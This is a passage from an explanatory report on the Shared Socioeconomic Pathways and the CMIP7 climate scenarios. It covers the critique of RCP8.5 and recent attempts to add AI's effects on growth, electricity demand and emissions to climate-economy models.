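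These choices produce a wide range of incomes. Average world income per person in 2100 is almost $140,000 in SSP5 and about $20,000 in SSP3, in 2005 prices adjusted for differences in the cost of living. It was a little under $10,000 in 2010, so it grows by about 3% a year in SSP5 and 0.8% in SSP3. Including population growth, the world economy grows by about 3% a year in SSP5 and 1.5% in SSP3.

The range of growth paths is narrower than the range of incomes suggests. According to Riahi and colleagues, growth slows over time in every pathway, and its average rate in the second half of the century is about half that in the first. No pathway has a long acceleration or a lasting collapse. *On growth projections in the shared socioeconomic pathways* (2019) argues that steady convergence without major disruptions doesn't resemble the economic history of developing countries. Dellink's paper acknowledges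 that wars and natural disasters can disrupt growth for long periods or change its trend permanently. But none of the five pathways includes such a shock, so a study of how poor countries would cope with climate change may rely on incomes that are too high even if it uses SSP3.

### From a sentence to 126 billion tonnes

Six teams fed the population and GDP figures into their integrated assessment models, which compute the economy together with energy, land use and emissions. For each pathway, the researchers chose one team's run as the "marker", the version they recommend to people who can't use every run. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research provided the marker for SSP5.

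The storyline of SSP5 describes rapid technological progress and investment in education, together with "the exploitation of abundant fossil fuel resources". The first part of that sentence led to the high ratings for productivity and schooling, and through them to 7 billion people with an average income of $140,000. The second part led the modellers to assume plentiful fossil fuels. In the marker run, energy demand more than triples over the century and coal provides a growing share of it. Carbon dioxide emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes a year in 2100, according to Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, an explainer for Carbon Brief. The numbers fit together like this:

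CO₂ = people × income per head × CO₂ per dollar

126 billion tonnes ≈ 7 billion × $140,000 × 0.13 kg

In 2010, the world emitted a little over half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per dollar of output. Even in SSP5, emissions per dollar fall by more than three-quarters by 2100, but total emissions more than triple because the economy becomes almost fifteen times larger.

SSP3's economy in 2100 is about $250 trillion (12.6 billion people × $20,000 per person), only about a quarter the size of SSP5's. It still produces a lot of warming because people in a poor and divided world keep burning coal and are slow to adopt cleaner technology.

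Riahi and colleagues selected the markers for how well they represented the storylines and how well the five fitted together, not as averages or best estimates. They also published the other teams' runs, which show how much the results depend on the model. For SSP3, radiative forcing (the extra energy that the atmosphere traps) in 2100 ranges from 6.7 to 8.0 watts per square metre (W/m²) across the models, even though every team started from the same storyline, population and GDP.

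The five markers also come from five different models, so a comparison of SSP1 with SSP5 partly compares a Dutch model with a German one. Fujimori, Hasegawa and colleagues call these effects model "fingerprints" in *Gridded emissions and land-use data for 2005–2100* (2018). They removed the fingerprints by running all the pathways through a single Japanese model, in 24 combinations of pathway and climate target. Those runs differ only in their storylines and targets, but their results still depend on the quirks of that one model.

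### Why society, climate and policy are separate

For the IPCC's 2000 scenarios, researchers worked in sequence. Scenario writers projected emissions, then climate modellers computed the warming, and other researchers could study the damage only after that, often years later. The new framework let these groups work at the same time. Climate modellers started from four pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations, named after their radiative forcing in 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 W/m². Meanwhile, other researchers developed the SSPs, assuming no new climate policies and no damage from climate change.

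A third component, the shared policy assumptions, describes how each world would cut emissions. In SSP1, all countries cooperate from 2020. In SSP3, richer regions join a global effort between 2020 and 2040, and poorer ones between 2030 and 2050. A modeller starts with an SSP, adds its policy assumptions, and raises the price of carbon until forcing falls to the chosen level. Repeating this for different SSPs and forcing levels produces a grid with societies along one side and climate outcomes along the other.

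The grid lets researchers hold society fixed and vary the climate to see the effects of warming, or hold the climate target fixed and vary society to see how much social conditions affect the cost of meeting it. For example, limiting forcing to 2.6 W/m², roughly a 2°C target, requires an average carbon price of about $9 a tonne in the SSP1 marker and $25 in the SSP5 marker (discounted over the century).

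Some squares of the grid are empty because no model could reach 2.6 W/m² from SSP3, and only SSP5 reached 8.5 W/m² without climate policy. The framework can therefore help check whether a society and a climate outcome are consistent, although Riahi and colleagues warn that a target the models can't reach may still be possible in reality, and that one they can reach may be impossible.

Two features of the design weaken the cost comparison. For SSP2, the carbon price needed to meet the same target ranges from $10 to $110 depending on the model, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of storyline. Riahi and colleagues also chose the policy assumptions primarily to reinforce each pathway's place on the mitigation axis. Cutting emissions would be expected to cost more in SSP5 than in SSP1 if the modellers also gave SSP5 a slower start on climate policy.

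The SSPs' designers deliberately accepted an inconsistency by leaving out climate damage. In SSP5 without climate policy, the world warms by more than 4°C, but incomes grow as if there were no warming. This makes sense because a researcher who wants to estimate the damage needs a starting point that doesn't already include it. However, the SSPs' incomes are therefore not projections of what people would earn in those climates. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, say that their newer scenarios are plausible only if we assume no climate impacts, and that this matters most for the scenarios with the most warming.

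### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The IPCC published its 2000 scenarios without probabilities. In *Nature* the following year, the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued that this was a mistake, because policymakers have to weigh how bad an outcome would be against how likely it is, and they will make up their own probabilities if experts don't provide any. Two of the scenarios' developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that emissions depend on human choices, including choices people make after reading the scenarios. They did not think anyone could estimate the probability of such a future the way a physicist estimates the uncertainty in a measurement.

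Schneider was right that users assign their own probabilities to scenarios. Suppose a sea wall costs £10 million and would prevent £60 million of damage, but only in the scenario with the highest emissions. The wall is worth building if that scenario has more than about a 17% chance. A council with a set of five scenarios might treat them as equally likely, give the highest one a 20% chance, and build the wall. With a set of seven, the same reasoning gives 14%, and the council doesn't build it, so the decision depends on how many scenarios were published.

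Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities. They note that several groups have recently produced probabilistic emissions projections, but they think these depend on subjective judgements that many researchers don't share. However, they judge probability without using numbers when they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring" and expect their highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument is a good reason to treat any probability as rough and to update it often, but a weaker reason to publish none, since the experts already rely on their sense of what is likely to decide which scenarios to drop.

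### Was the highest scenario ever business as usual?

People who have several scenarios and no probabilities often pick one and treat it as the forecast. In the 1990s many researchers did this with a high-emission scenario called IS92a, although the IPCC had explicitly recommended using the whole set. Later, many did the same with RCP8.5, the highest of the four concentration pathways, and its successor SSP5-8.5, which combines the SSP5 storyline with 8.5 W/m² of forcing. They called both "business as usual", meaning a world with no new climate policies.

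Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in 2020, as did Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie in 2021, arguing that the scenario assumed an implausible amount of future coal use. The SSPs support their case, since only one of the five reaches 8.5 W/m² even though none includes new climate policy. The middle-of-the-road pathway, the natural candidate for business as usual, reaches about 6.5.

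Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in 2020. They found that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the scenario, and that RCP8.5 was the closest match to existing policies through mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on high estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil-fuel emissions were already heading well below the scenario. A close match over fifteen years is also weak evidence about 2100, because most of the scenarios differ little in their early years.

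Other researchers defend the scenario as a stress test. Strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural weather variation, and forests and soils might release more carbon than expected. Those are good reasons to run the scenario, but they don't show that the world is heading toward it.

The scenario developers have now largely accepted the criticism. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. The word "become" leaves open how likely such emissions were originally. Hausfather estimates that real progress explains about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference between SSP5-8.5 and the warming expected under current policies, and that the rest was never likely. This estimate is rough because it depends on what would have happened without that progress, and Hausfather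 has been on one side of this dispute since 2020.

The use of RCP8.5 also led to a less noticed inconsistency. Many studies of climate damage combined its warming with SSP3's poor and vulnerable population. This applied the climate of a world with an average income of $140,000 to people with an average income of $20,000, even though no model had produced that much warming under SSP3. Riahi and colleagues recognized in 2017 that the framework had no scenario with both very high warming and high vulnerability, and suggested creating one by giving SSP3 faster economic growth.

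### What the new scenarios and data changed

Climate modelling groups run their simulations in coordinated rounds under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The scenarios for the seventh round, CMIP7, came out in 2026. According to ScenarioMIP (2026), the group that coordinates the scenarios, seven modelling teams took part, and each scenario again has a marker, chosen from the versions produced by several models. The table gives the main results from Hausfather's explainer. The warming figures are median estimates from a simple climate model.

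| CMIP7 scenario | Built on | CO₂ in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | SSP3 | 55 | 3.3°C |
| Medium | SSP2 | 34 | 2.9°C |
| High-to-low | SSP5 | −1 | 2.8°C |
| Medium-low | SSP2 | −9 | 2.3°C |
| Low | SSP2 | −9 | 1.8°C |
| Low-to-negative | SSP2 | −25 | 1.7°C |
| Very low | SSP1 | −6 | 1.6°C |

The highest scenario has less than half of SSP5-8.5's emissions in 2100. The developers also dropped the baselines without climate policy. The Medium scenario keeps policies as they were in 2025, and High assumes governments roll them back. This gives users a more realistic reference case, although the developers warn that Medium is not a "most likely" scenario.

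The High scenario is built on SSP3 rather than SSP5. The modelling teams found that versions of the two pathways gave similar emissions, and chose SSP3, the poorer and more divided world, because it is more useful for studying severe risks. The scenario combines high emissions with high vulnerability, which many researchers had previously been doing for themselves. Even with the lower emissions, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate turns out to be very sensitive, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the integrated assessment modellers' association.

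Four of the seven scenarios use SSP2 and none uses SSP4, so the set covers a wide range of emissions but a much narrower range of societies. Van Vuuren and colleagues call the storylines illustrative, because many different societies could produce the same emissions. The set is sufficient for climate modellers, but anyone who used it to study jobs or inequality would mostly be studying one kind of society.

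*Updating the economic projections of the SSPs* (Dellink, Chateau and colleagues, 2024) kept the five storylines and most of the method but recomputed all the drivers. The drivers had to be recomputed because new data for the starting year change each country's estimated distance from its frontier, and therefore its projected growth for decades afterwards. The projections now start from forecasts to 2028 that take account of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. After 2028, countries still converge smoothly, so the criticism about missing disruptions still applies.

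Population is higher in the updated release, and most pathways are poorer. In SSP2, the 2100 population is 9.9 billion, 1 billion more than before, while total GDP hardly changes, so income per head falls by about a tenth. Because both versions are called SSP2, a researcher could combine the new GDP with the old population without noticing, and would then overstate income per head by about 11%.

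## What do the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways leave out about AI?

The SSPs' storylines, which the 2024 update left unchanged, hardly mention digital technology. In *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2025) report that digitalisation (the use of data and digital technologies, from the internet to AI) comes up only in SSP5, in connection with global institutions. They see the same omission in the thousands of SSP-based scenarios that the IPCC reviewed in 2022.

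The storylines by O'Neill and colleagues differ in how fast new technology is developed and how readily it spreads between countries. Most of the detail on technology is about energy, such as whether investment goes into renewables or fossil fuels.

The SSPs' GDP projections include some contribution from AI in g, the growth rate of the productivity frontier, but nobody has said how much.

### Could AI make the pathways obsolete?

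Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024), in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways*, argue that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete. AI could raise productivity, change what people study, or let more people work far from cities. It could also weaken the relationships between drivers. For example, the economists behind the SSPs assume that a better-educated workforce is more productive, but education may raise productivity less if AI does much of the skilled work.

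But AI could affect every driver without making the five pathways obsolete. Average income in 2100 already varies about sevenfold across them, so a moderate boost to growth would leave the world inside that range. The pathways would become obsolete if incomes grew much faster than in SSP5, or if AI led to a combination of drivers that no pathway contains.

The second kind of failure can occur without extraordinary growth. A planner who wants to study hostile blocs racing to develop AI won't find a close match among the SSPs. Technology develops slowly in SSP3, the pathway with a divided world. It develops rapidly in SSP1 and SSP5, but it also spreads rapidly between countries, which rivals would try to prevent. SSP4 comes closest, with rapid progress in high-tech economies, but its main division is between rich and poor.

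In *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?*, Rylander (2024) reports that Carlsen sees three possible directions for scenario research. Researchers could give up on long-term social scenarios because the uncertainty is too great, keep a database of drivers and combine them differently for each question, or use AI to help build scenarios. Giving up has a drawback, because anyone who estimates climate damage in 2080 has to make assumptions about population and income. The database approach is similar to the morphological and cross-impact methods, and would let the planner combine fast AI progress with regional rivalry.

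Carlsen tried the third option on a small scale by asking ChatGPT 3.5 to compare the five storylines, then checking its answer against a numerical measure of how far apart they are. The chatbot paired SSP2 with SSP4, which are also the closest pair on that measure, and picked out SSP3 as unusual. It also paired SSP1 with SSP5, although SSP1 is slightly closer to SSP2 on the same measure. The exercise took less than 15 minutes.

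This is weak evidence of what AI can do for scenario writers today, because the model is now very old and comparing five finished texts is much easier than writing a good new one. Comparing the five also can't reveal anything they all leave out. Carlsen's own concern is that researchers can't trace or repeat the steps a chatbot takes to reach its answer.

### A call for standard AI scenarios

In April 2024, seven researchers led by Amy Luers called in *Nature* for a standard set of scenarios for AI's effect on emissions. In *Our Nature commentary on AI scenarios, out today*, Koomey (2024), one of the seven, quotes their conclusion that governments, companies and investors need such a set to make sound decisions about AI and net zero. Enago's summary of the proposal, *AI's Impact on Climate*, describes scenarios ranging from a reference case without widespread AI adoption to an aspirational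 case in which the world meets the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

Under the proposal, researchers would link AI to the SSPs and other established frameworks, and develop better ways to quantify its direct and indirect effects on emissions. AI companies would share data on energy use and computing demand in a secure, anonymised form. The scenarios would be updated at least every year or two, and an international consortium would do the work and keep its data and models open.

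The case for frequent updates looks stronger now than it did then. Enago gives an estimate of 7 to 11 TWh a year for the electricity used by large AI models, growing by 30% to 40% a year. Even the top of both ranges gives only about 15 TWh after one year. Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, cite a study that starts from 100 TWh for AI in 2025. The two figures probably cover different systems, which may explain much of the gap. Still, anyone who had fixed a scenario's starting point in 2024 would have wanted to revisit it within a year.

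The proposed reference case is also out of date because it assumes no widespread AI adoption. It is now a counterfactual, much like the baselines without climate policy that the CMIP7 developers dropped.

### Adding a digital variable

Fan and colleagues' 2025 paper adds digital technology to the existing pathways. They needed a measure with a long record in many countries, and chose the UN's E-Government Development Index. It scores countries from 0 to 1 on telecommunications, human capital (a stand-in for digital skills) and online services. Using data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2020, they fitted this equation:

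digital score = country constant + β₁ × GDP per head + β₂ × population + β₃ × R&D spending

The constant, known as a fixed effect, captures lasting differences between countries in traits such as trust and culture. GDP per head represents what a country can afford, population the size of its market, and research and development (R&D) its capacity to innovate. The equation accounts for 78% of the variation in the scores. GDP per head has the most influence. An extra $10,000 per person raises a country's score by about 0.1.

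The published coefficient for R&D is less than a billionth. The results table states R&D as a percentage of GDP, so a reader who applied the equation as printed would in effect leave R&D out of the score. The regression presumably used another unit.

Fan and colleagues projected the scores to 2050 using each pathway's GDP and population. The SSPs have no R&D figures, so they estimated those from GDP. Sweden's score rises from 0.94 in 2020 to 1.25 in 2050, above the index's maximum of 1, so the projected scores are useful only for comparing countries and years. The next table compares Fan and colleagues' ratings with the storylines' original assumptions about technology.

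| Pathway | Technology development in the storyline | Digital level | Digital divide between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Rapid | Medium-high | Medium-low |
| SSP2 | Medium, uneven | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| SSP3 | Slow | Low | High |
| SSP4 | Rapid in high-tech economies and sectors, slow elsewhere | Medium-low | High-medium |
| SSP5 | Rapid | High | Low |

Fan and colleagues call a country's digital level low or very low if its score is in the bottom half of all projected scores from 2020 to 2050, across all pathways. In 2050, 5% to 45% of the sampled population lives in such countries, depending on the pathway, with the highest share in SSP3. Another 15% to 53% live in countries with high or very high levels. These shares also depend on which countries are in the sample. When Fan and colleagues applied the equation to 180 countries, the share living in countries with low or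 very low levels under SSP3 was 35% (about 3.5 billion people) instead of 45%.

In SSP2, Western Europe reaches North America's 2020 level by 2025, the former Soviet Union by 2035, and Sub-Saharan Africa only in 2085. The 2085 date may be optimistic, because the sample includes just two countries from Sub-Saharan Africa and they tend to be richer than average.

Fan and colleagues tested the equation by predicting scores for 2022. The errors were below 3%, and no region moved by more than one place in the ranking. But a two-year test is short for a thirty-year projection. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so the data contain almost nothing about how generative AI spreads. The index also has no separate component for AI.

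### Growth affects technology, but technology doesn't affect growth

Up to 2050, the only inputs to the equation that change are derived from the SSPs' GDP and population, so the digital score largely restates the growth assumptions. In SSP3, for example, no country with a low digital level has an average income above $50,000. An equation driven mainly by income would produce that pattern whether or not the digital divide compounds income inequality, as Fan and colleagues say it does.

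The equation does not account for the effect of digital technology on GDP. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that digital technology can raise productivity and speed up growth, but the SSPs' GDP figures stay unchanged. If someone added to SSP5's storyline that AI does most office work by 2045, the projected income for that year would be the same, so the extended pathways fail the test of whether the growth figures change with the storyline.

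The missing feedback also affects the estimates from past data. If digital technology raised incomes between 2003 and 2020, β₁ includes some of that effect as well as the effect of income on technology. Because the equation has no term for the passage of time, β₁ may also reflect some of the spread of phones and internet access that would have happened without income growth. The equation would then underestimate digital adoption in slow-growing SSP3.

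The population term has an odd effect too. South Asia ranks sixth of the twelve regions in SSP3 but only tenth in SSP5, the richer and more digital world, mainly because its population grows more slowly there. A larger market may attract digital services, but having fewer people seems unlikely to hold a region back that much. The population term may partly reflect the passage of time, since population was growing in most countries while the internet spread.

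Fan and colleagues consider the missing feedback a more fundamental problem than the uncertainty of their projections. They reply that they deliberately took the SSPs as given, and that the SSPs also leave out the effect of climate damage on growth. Researchers who added gender inequality and the rule of law to the pathways faced the same problem. In their view, such extensions are valuable because they make an uncertainty explicit, so others can study it.

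The comparison with climate damage only partly works, because the SSPs leave out that damage completely but don't assume zero AI. Suppose the productivity frontier grows by 1% a year, and digital technology accounts for 0.2 points of that. If AI triples the digital contribution to 0.6 points, the frontier grows by 1.4% a year, and after 75 years it is about 35% higher than it would have been at 1%. A researcher who doesn't know about the original 0.2 points might add the full 0.6 and get 1.6% growth, which would make the frontier 56% higher. To add the feedback correctly, someone first has to decide how much of the frontier's growth rate, g, already comes from digital technology.

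### What if the trend breaks?

A regression on past data also assumes that past relationships will continue. Fan and colleagues accept that an AI breakthrough could cause a sudden change that their smooth projections can't show. They suggest studying such changes with sensitivity analysis or what-if scenarios inside the SSP framework. They allow that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, might require an entirely new framework, and cite Carlsen's commentary. Carlsen and Somya Joshi co-wrote both papers.

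In a 2026 paper on data centres, Fan and colleagues found that the relationship between the digital score and data centres' electricity use reversed within a few years. Between 2010 and 2017, a 1% rise in the score was associated with a 0.5% fall in electricity use, because efficiency improved so fast. Between 2020 and 2024, it was associated with a 7.5% rise. A projection made in 2017 from the earlier data would have got the direction wrong.

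To handle the break, they used the two periods as lower and upper bounds and took the AI boom up to 2030 from International Energy Agency estimates. AI is therefore an external input to the projection and isn't derived from the digital score. The difference between the two bounds affects 2050 demand more than the choice of pathway does in North America and Europe, but less in Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa.

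### Extend the pathways or build new ones?

The main argument for extending the SSPs is that climate researchers already use them. A study that adds a digital variable to SSP2 can still be compared with earlier SSP2 studies, and nobody has to redo the population projections. IIASA's *New SSP Extensions Explorer launched in open access* describes a tool that collects such additions. Extensions are also quick to produce, which matters because AI changes every few months.

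*Digitalisation impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, by Wilson, Krey and colleagues, extends the pathways more flexibly. It keeps SSP2 as the baseline and raises or lowers energy demand directly, depending on whether digital technology helps or undermines climate goals. For example, energy use by trucks in eastern Europe in 2050 can be 17% higher or lower. The modellers choose these adjustments, which breaks the dependence on past trends. The method still doesn't connect AI to economic growth, and Wilson and colleagues note that nobody has yet reconciled economists' projections of AI productivity gains with detailed energy models.

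The argument for new pathways is that adding a variable to the SSPs can't correct the relationships they already assume. If AI changes how education affects productivity, the GDP figures are wrong in all five pathways. Extensions also inherit the SSPs' combinations of drivers. Fan and colleagues' method always gives SSP3 a low digital level because SSP3 is poor, so it can't represent an AI race between rival blocs.

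*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* offers a new framework based on AI growth, AI policy and climate policy. Its four scenarios are an AI race, an AI flop, one in which AI helps meet climate goals, and one in which AI works against them. A new framework allows combinations that the SSPs don't have, but it doesn't guarantee consistency. The paper's supplement lists ten model inputs that experts estimated, and neither GDP nor population is among them. Yet the experts' high estimate is that AI raises demand for material goods by 87% by 2040, which is hard to imagine without higher incomes.

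AI also uses the same amount of electricity in the flop scenario as in the climate-aligned scenario, even though it cuts the cost of renewables by 40% in the climate-aligned one. That is possible if AI becomes very efficient, but the storyline needs to include this.

The SSPs' coordinators haven't decided between the two approaches. In February 2026 they launched a review, the *Scenario Evolution Process*, which runs until 2030 and could lead to anything from a minor update to a fundamental redesign. The gaps they list are unrealistic baselines without climate policy, weak treatment of inequality, and the need to treat nature and human well-being as goals. They don't list AI, though they ask whether storylines should include shocks and sudden changes of path. *Community Scenarios beyond the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (van Ruijven, Ebi and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for an expert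 workshop in 2027 to propose the next steps. Bas van Ruijven, who co-chairs the review's working group, also co-wrote the paper by Wilson and colleagues, which urges the review to include digitalisation explicitly.

As a middle course, economists could keep the five storylines, as they did in 2024, but split g into an AI part and a part for everything else, then run each pathway with low, medium and high AI growth. This would give 15 combinations, including SSP3 with fast AI progress, and researchers could drop those that don't make sense. This approach would fix the growth figures with much less work than creating a new set of pathways, but only if the model's other relationships, such as the one between schooling and productivity, still hold in a world with advanced AI.

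## How far do climate and energy projections move when AI is added?

Researchers have begun adding AI to climate and energy models, but they disagree about the size and direction of its effect. In one study, AI adds up to 0.8°C to warming by 2100. In a set of scenarios from the oil company Shell, a world with an AI-driven boom is half a degree cooler in 2100 than a stagnant, divided one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group allowed AI to change.

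### Three kinds of sensitivity analysis

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone. One example is the emissions of the world's data centres in 2050, which equal their electricity use times the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. In the SSP2 projection by Fan and colleagues, data centres use about 2,500 TWh from grids that emit 338 grams per kilowatt-hour, which makes 845 million tonnes. Using their high demand estimate of 4,300 TWh instead adds about 610 million tonnes. If demand stays at 2,500 TWh but the electricity comes from solar power at 40 grams per kilowatt-hour, emissions fall by 745 million tonnes.

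High demand and solar power together produce 172 million tonnes (4,300 TWh × 40 grams per kWh), whereas adding those two effects separately would give about 710 million, because extra demand adds much less to emissions when the power is clean. Analysts find such interactions by varying several assumptions at once, often in thousands of random combinations (Monte Carlo simulation). The spread of the results depends on the ranges they choose, whether related assumptions move together, and which assumptions they hold fixed.

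Neither method changes the model's equations, so neither can show AI making the economy grow faster in a model that takes GDP as an input. To test for that effect, a modeller has to add an equation or switch to a different model.

### AI inside a climate-economy model

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, made a change of that kind to DICE-2023, the latest version of a small integrated assessment model that the economist William Nordhaus created in the early 1990s. DICE treats the world as one economy and computes how much it should invest, and under some policies how much it should cut emissions, to give people the most welfare over time. Ye and colleagues added a sector that produces AI from its own capital and labour. Its output raises the growth of productivity:

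productivity growth = DICE's original rate + θ × (AI output − AI output already in DICE) × A^(−β)

A is the level of productivity and θ is the strength of AI's effect. The last term shrinks as productivity rises, on the theory that new ideas get harder to find. The subtraction in the middle avoids double counting the AI already included in the original projection. To estimate that amount, Ye and colleagues held AI investment at its observed share of output and adjusted the model until it reproduced DICE's economy and emissions. This is sensible, though it assumes the original projection implicitly kept AI investment at today's share.

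In the model, AI also lets machines take over more tasks, adds carbon emissions from its data centres, cuts emissions elsewhere through its applications, and reduces climate damage, for example through better flood warnings.

Ye and colleagues ran one case in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which its effect resembles that of an industrial revolution. The table compares both cases with DICE under weak climate policy.

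| | DICE | AI like earlier IT | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Added by economy-wide effects | | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Added by computing | | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Saved by AI applications | | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Highest warming this century | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
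| Damage from one more tonne of CO₂ in 2050 | $166 | $126 | $396 |

The savings equal DICE's emissions plus the economy-wide and computing effects, minus the published total, so any inaccuracy in adding the effects this way carries over to the savings. In the modest case, counting only data centres would miss more than half of the added emissions. In the other case, computing adds about twice as much to emissions as the rest of the economy does.

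The 40.4 billion tonnes from computing is roughly what the whole world emits today, and there is some reason to doubt it. In the model, emissions from computing are proportional to the stock of AI capital. Ye and colleagues start from 220 million tonnes around 2020 (published estimates run from 38 to 330 million) and let emissions per dollar of capital fall along a preset path, so the figure for 2100 depends on extrapolating that path for eighty years. Even the modest case's 9.9 billion tonnes would correspond to about 29,000 TWh of electricity at the 338 grams per kilowatt-hour used above, nearly the world's total consumption in 2024. Some of those emissions come from building the equipment, so the true electricity figure would be lower, but still very large.

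The baseline is also high, at 61.8 billion tonnes in DICE compared with 55 billion in the highest of the new CMIP7 climate scenarios. The comparison is rough because Ye and colleagues describe their totals as greenhouse gas emissions. Their carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, reaching only about $43 by 2100. The 0.1°C and 0.8°C in their headline result are therefore estimates of AI's effect in a world that makes very little effort to cut emissions.

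A carbon price set to maximise welfare lowers warming in every case, but AI still adds to it. Under that price, warming this century reaches 2.6°C in DICE without AI, 2.8°C with modest AI and 3.3°C with revolutionary AI. People in the model are still better off with AI. Under weak policy, climate costs offset about a fifth of AI's benefits in the modest case and about a quarter in the revolutionary case. With the welfare-maximising carbon price, they offset less than 4% in either case.

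### The cost of carbon moves in both directions

The last row of the table shows the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne. In the modest case it falls from $166 to $126, even though both cases have more warming.

AI's help with adaptation explains the drop. When Ye and colleagues switched it off, the modest case gave $171, slightly more than DICE. They assume that AI could eventually cut the damage caused by 3°C of warming from 3.12% of world output to 1.81%, and that half of this reduction is achieved by 2050. They base the full reduction on published damage estimates for different sectors, but the share achieved by 2050 is a modelling choice. If AI turned out to be little help against floods and heat, the modest case would come out above DICE instead of below it.

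Under weak policy, revolutionary AI raises the social cost of carbon in 2050 to $396, because emissions and the size of the economy at risk grow too much for adaptation to compensate. (The paper's text gives $425, which its results table lists for the run without adaptation.) With the best carbon price, the cost is $105 in both AI cases, down from $132 in DICE. Revolutionary AI can therefore more than double the 2050 cost or cut it by a fifth, depending on governments' emissions policy.

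Ye and colleagues also ran 2,000 random combinations of three assumptions: how much AI helps adaptation, how fast computing becomes cleaner, and how much AI applications save. The shaded bands in their charts show the resulting spread. These bands don't cover the total uncertainty, because Ye and colleagues kept AI's effect on growth fixed within each growth case. They call this effect a deeper source of uncertainty, and switching between their two growth cases changes emissions in 2100 by 35 billion tonnes.

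A separate test varied five assumptions, adding the discount rate (how much less future welfare counts than present welfare) and the size of climate damage. In the modest case with the best carbon price, two alternative estimates of climate damage give a carbon cost for 2050 of $54 and $849. Adding AI moved the same figure by $27. In setting a carbon price, the long-standing dispute over how harmful warming is therefore matters far more than whether the model includes modest AI.

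### Expert estimates and four storylines

*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* gets its numbers from experts. Its supplement lists seventeen participants from universities, charities and technology companies, twelve of whom took part in the workshops and surveys. The study gives a low, medium and high value (the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles) for each of ten inputs, and each of its four storylines is built from these values. The AI race storyline, for example, uses the high value for eight of the ten inputs, including electricity use, the efficiency of fossil fuel extraction and the fall in the cost of renewables.

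If those eight inputs were independent, the chance of all of them reaching their 80th percentile would be 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 400,000. They aren't independent, since an AI boom would raise many of them together, and the storyline should give the reasons.

When the storylines are run through an integrated assessment model, cumulative carbon dioxide emissions by 2040 range from 11% above a baseline without AI to 1.4% below it. If the baseline were about 40 billion tonnes a year for fifteen years, the range would be from 66 billion tonnes more to 8 billion tonnes fewer.

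The 2040 horizon probably contributes to this lopsidedness. A new data centre uses electricity from the day it opens, while a cheaper solar panel or reactor design lowers emissions only as old power stations close. MIT Sloan's (2026) summary of research on AI and climate similarly describes AI's emissions as immediate and the innovations that might reduce them as speculative and delayed. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports, based on International Energy Agency (IEA) data, that companies are already building AI infrastructure much faster than they are adopting the AI tools that could cut the energy sector's emissions.

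### From terawatt-hours to gigawatts

The study expresses AI's electricity use as a percentage of all the electricity the world used in 2024. The high value for 2030 is 7.5%, or 2,309 TWh a year. Dividing by the number of hours in a year converts this to power:

2,309 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 0.264 terawatts = 264 GW

Part of this power goes to cooling and other overheads. Engineers measure these by power usage effectiveness, the total electricity a site uses divided by what its computers use. At a ratio of 1.3, which is reasonably efficient, the computers get 203 GW. The supplement gives a range from 165 GW at inefficient sites to 240 GW at the best ones.

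The 264 GW is an average load, so installed capacity would have to be higher. If sites drew 60% of their maximum power on average, AI would need 440 GW of data centre capacity worldwide, over seventy times what the British government thinks the UK needs for all data centres by 2030. Planners often compare an average load in one report with an installed capacity in another, which at 60% utilisation creates an error of a factor of 1.7.

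The conversion also shows how high the experts' estimates are. Their median for 2030, 4.5% of world electricity, is 1,395 TWh for AI alone, which is more than the roughly 1,250 TWh that Fan and colleagues report for *all* data centres in the IEA's highest case. The experts may have expected a faster boom than the IEA did, or they may have found a small percentage easier to agree to than the equivalent 159 GW.

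### Can AI cut costs without using much power?

In the climate-aligned storyline, AI uses 995 TWh of electricity in 2040, as little as in the flop and about an eighth of the 8,311 TWh in the AI race. Yet it reduces costs by as much as in the race, by 40% for renewables, 38% for carbon capture, 19% for nuclear power and 52% for passenger transport. In the flop, renewables get less than 2% cheaper.

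Very efficient AI could reconcile these numbers, but it would have to do eight times as much work per kilowatt-hour as AI in the race. The storyline would then need an explanation for why companies in the race didn't use the same technology, even though they would have every reason to save electricity.

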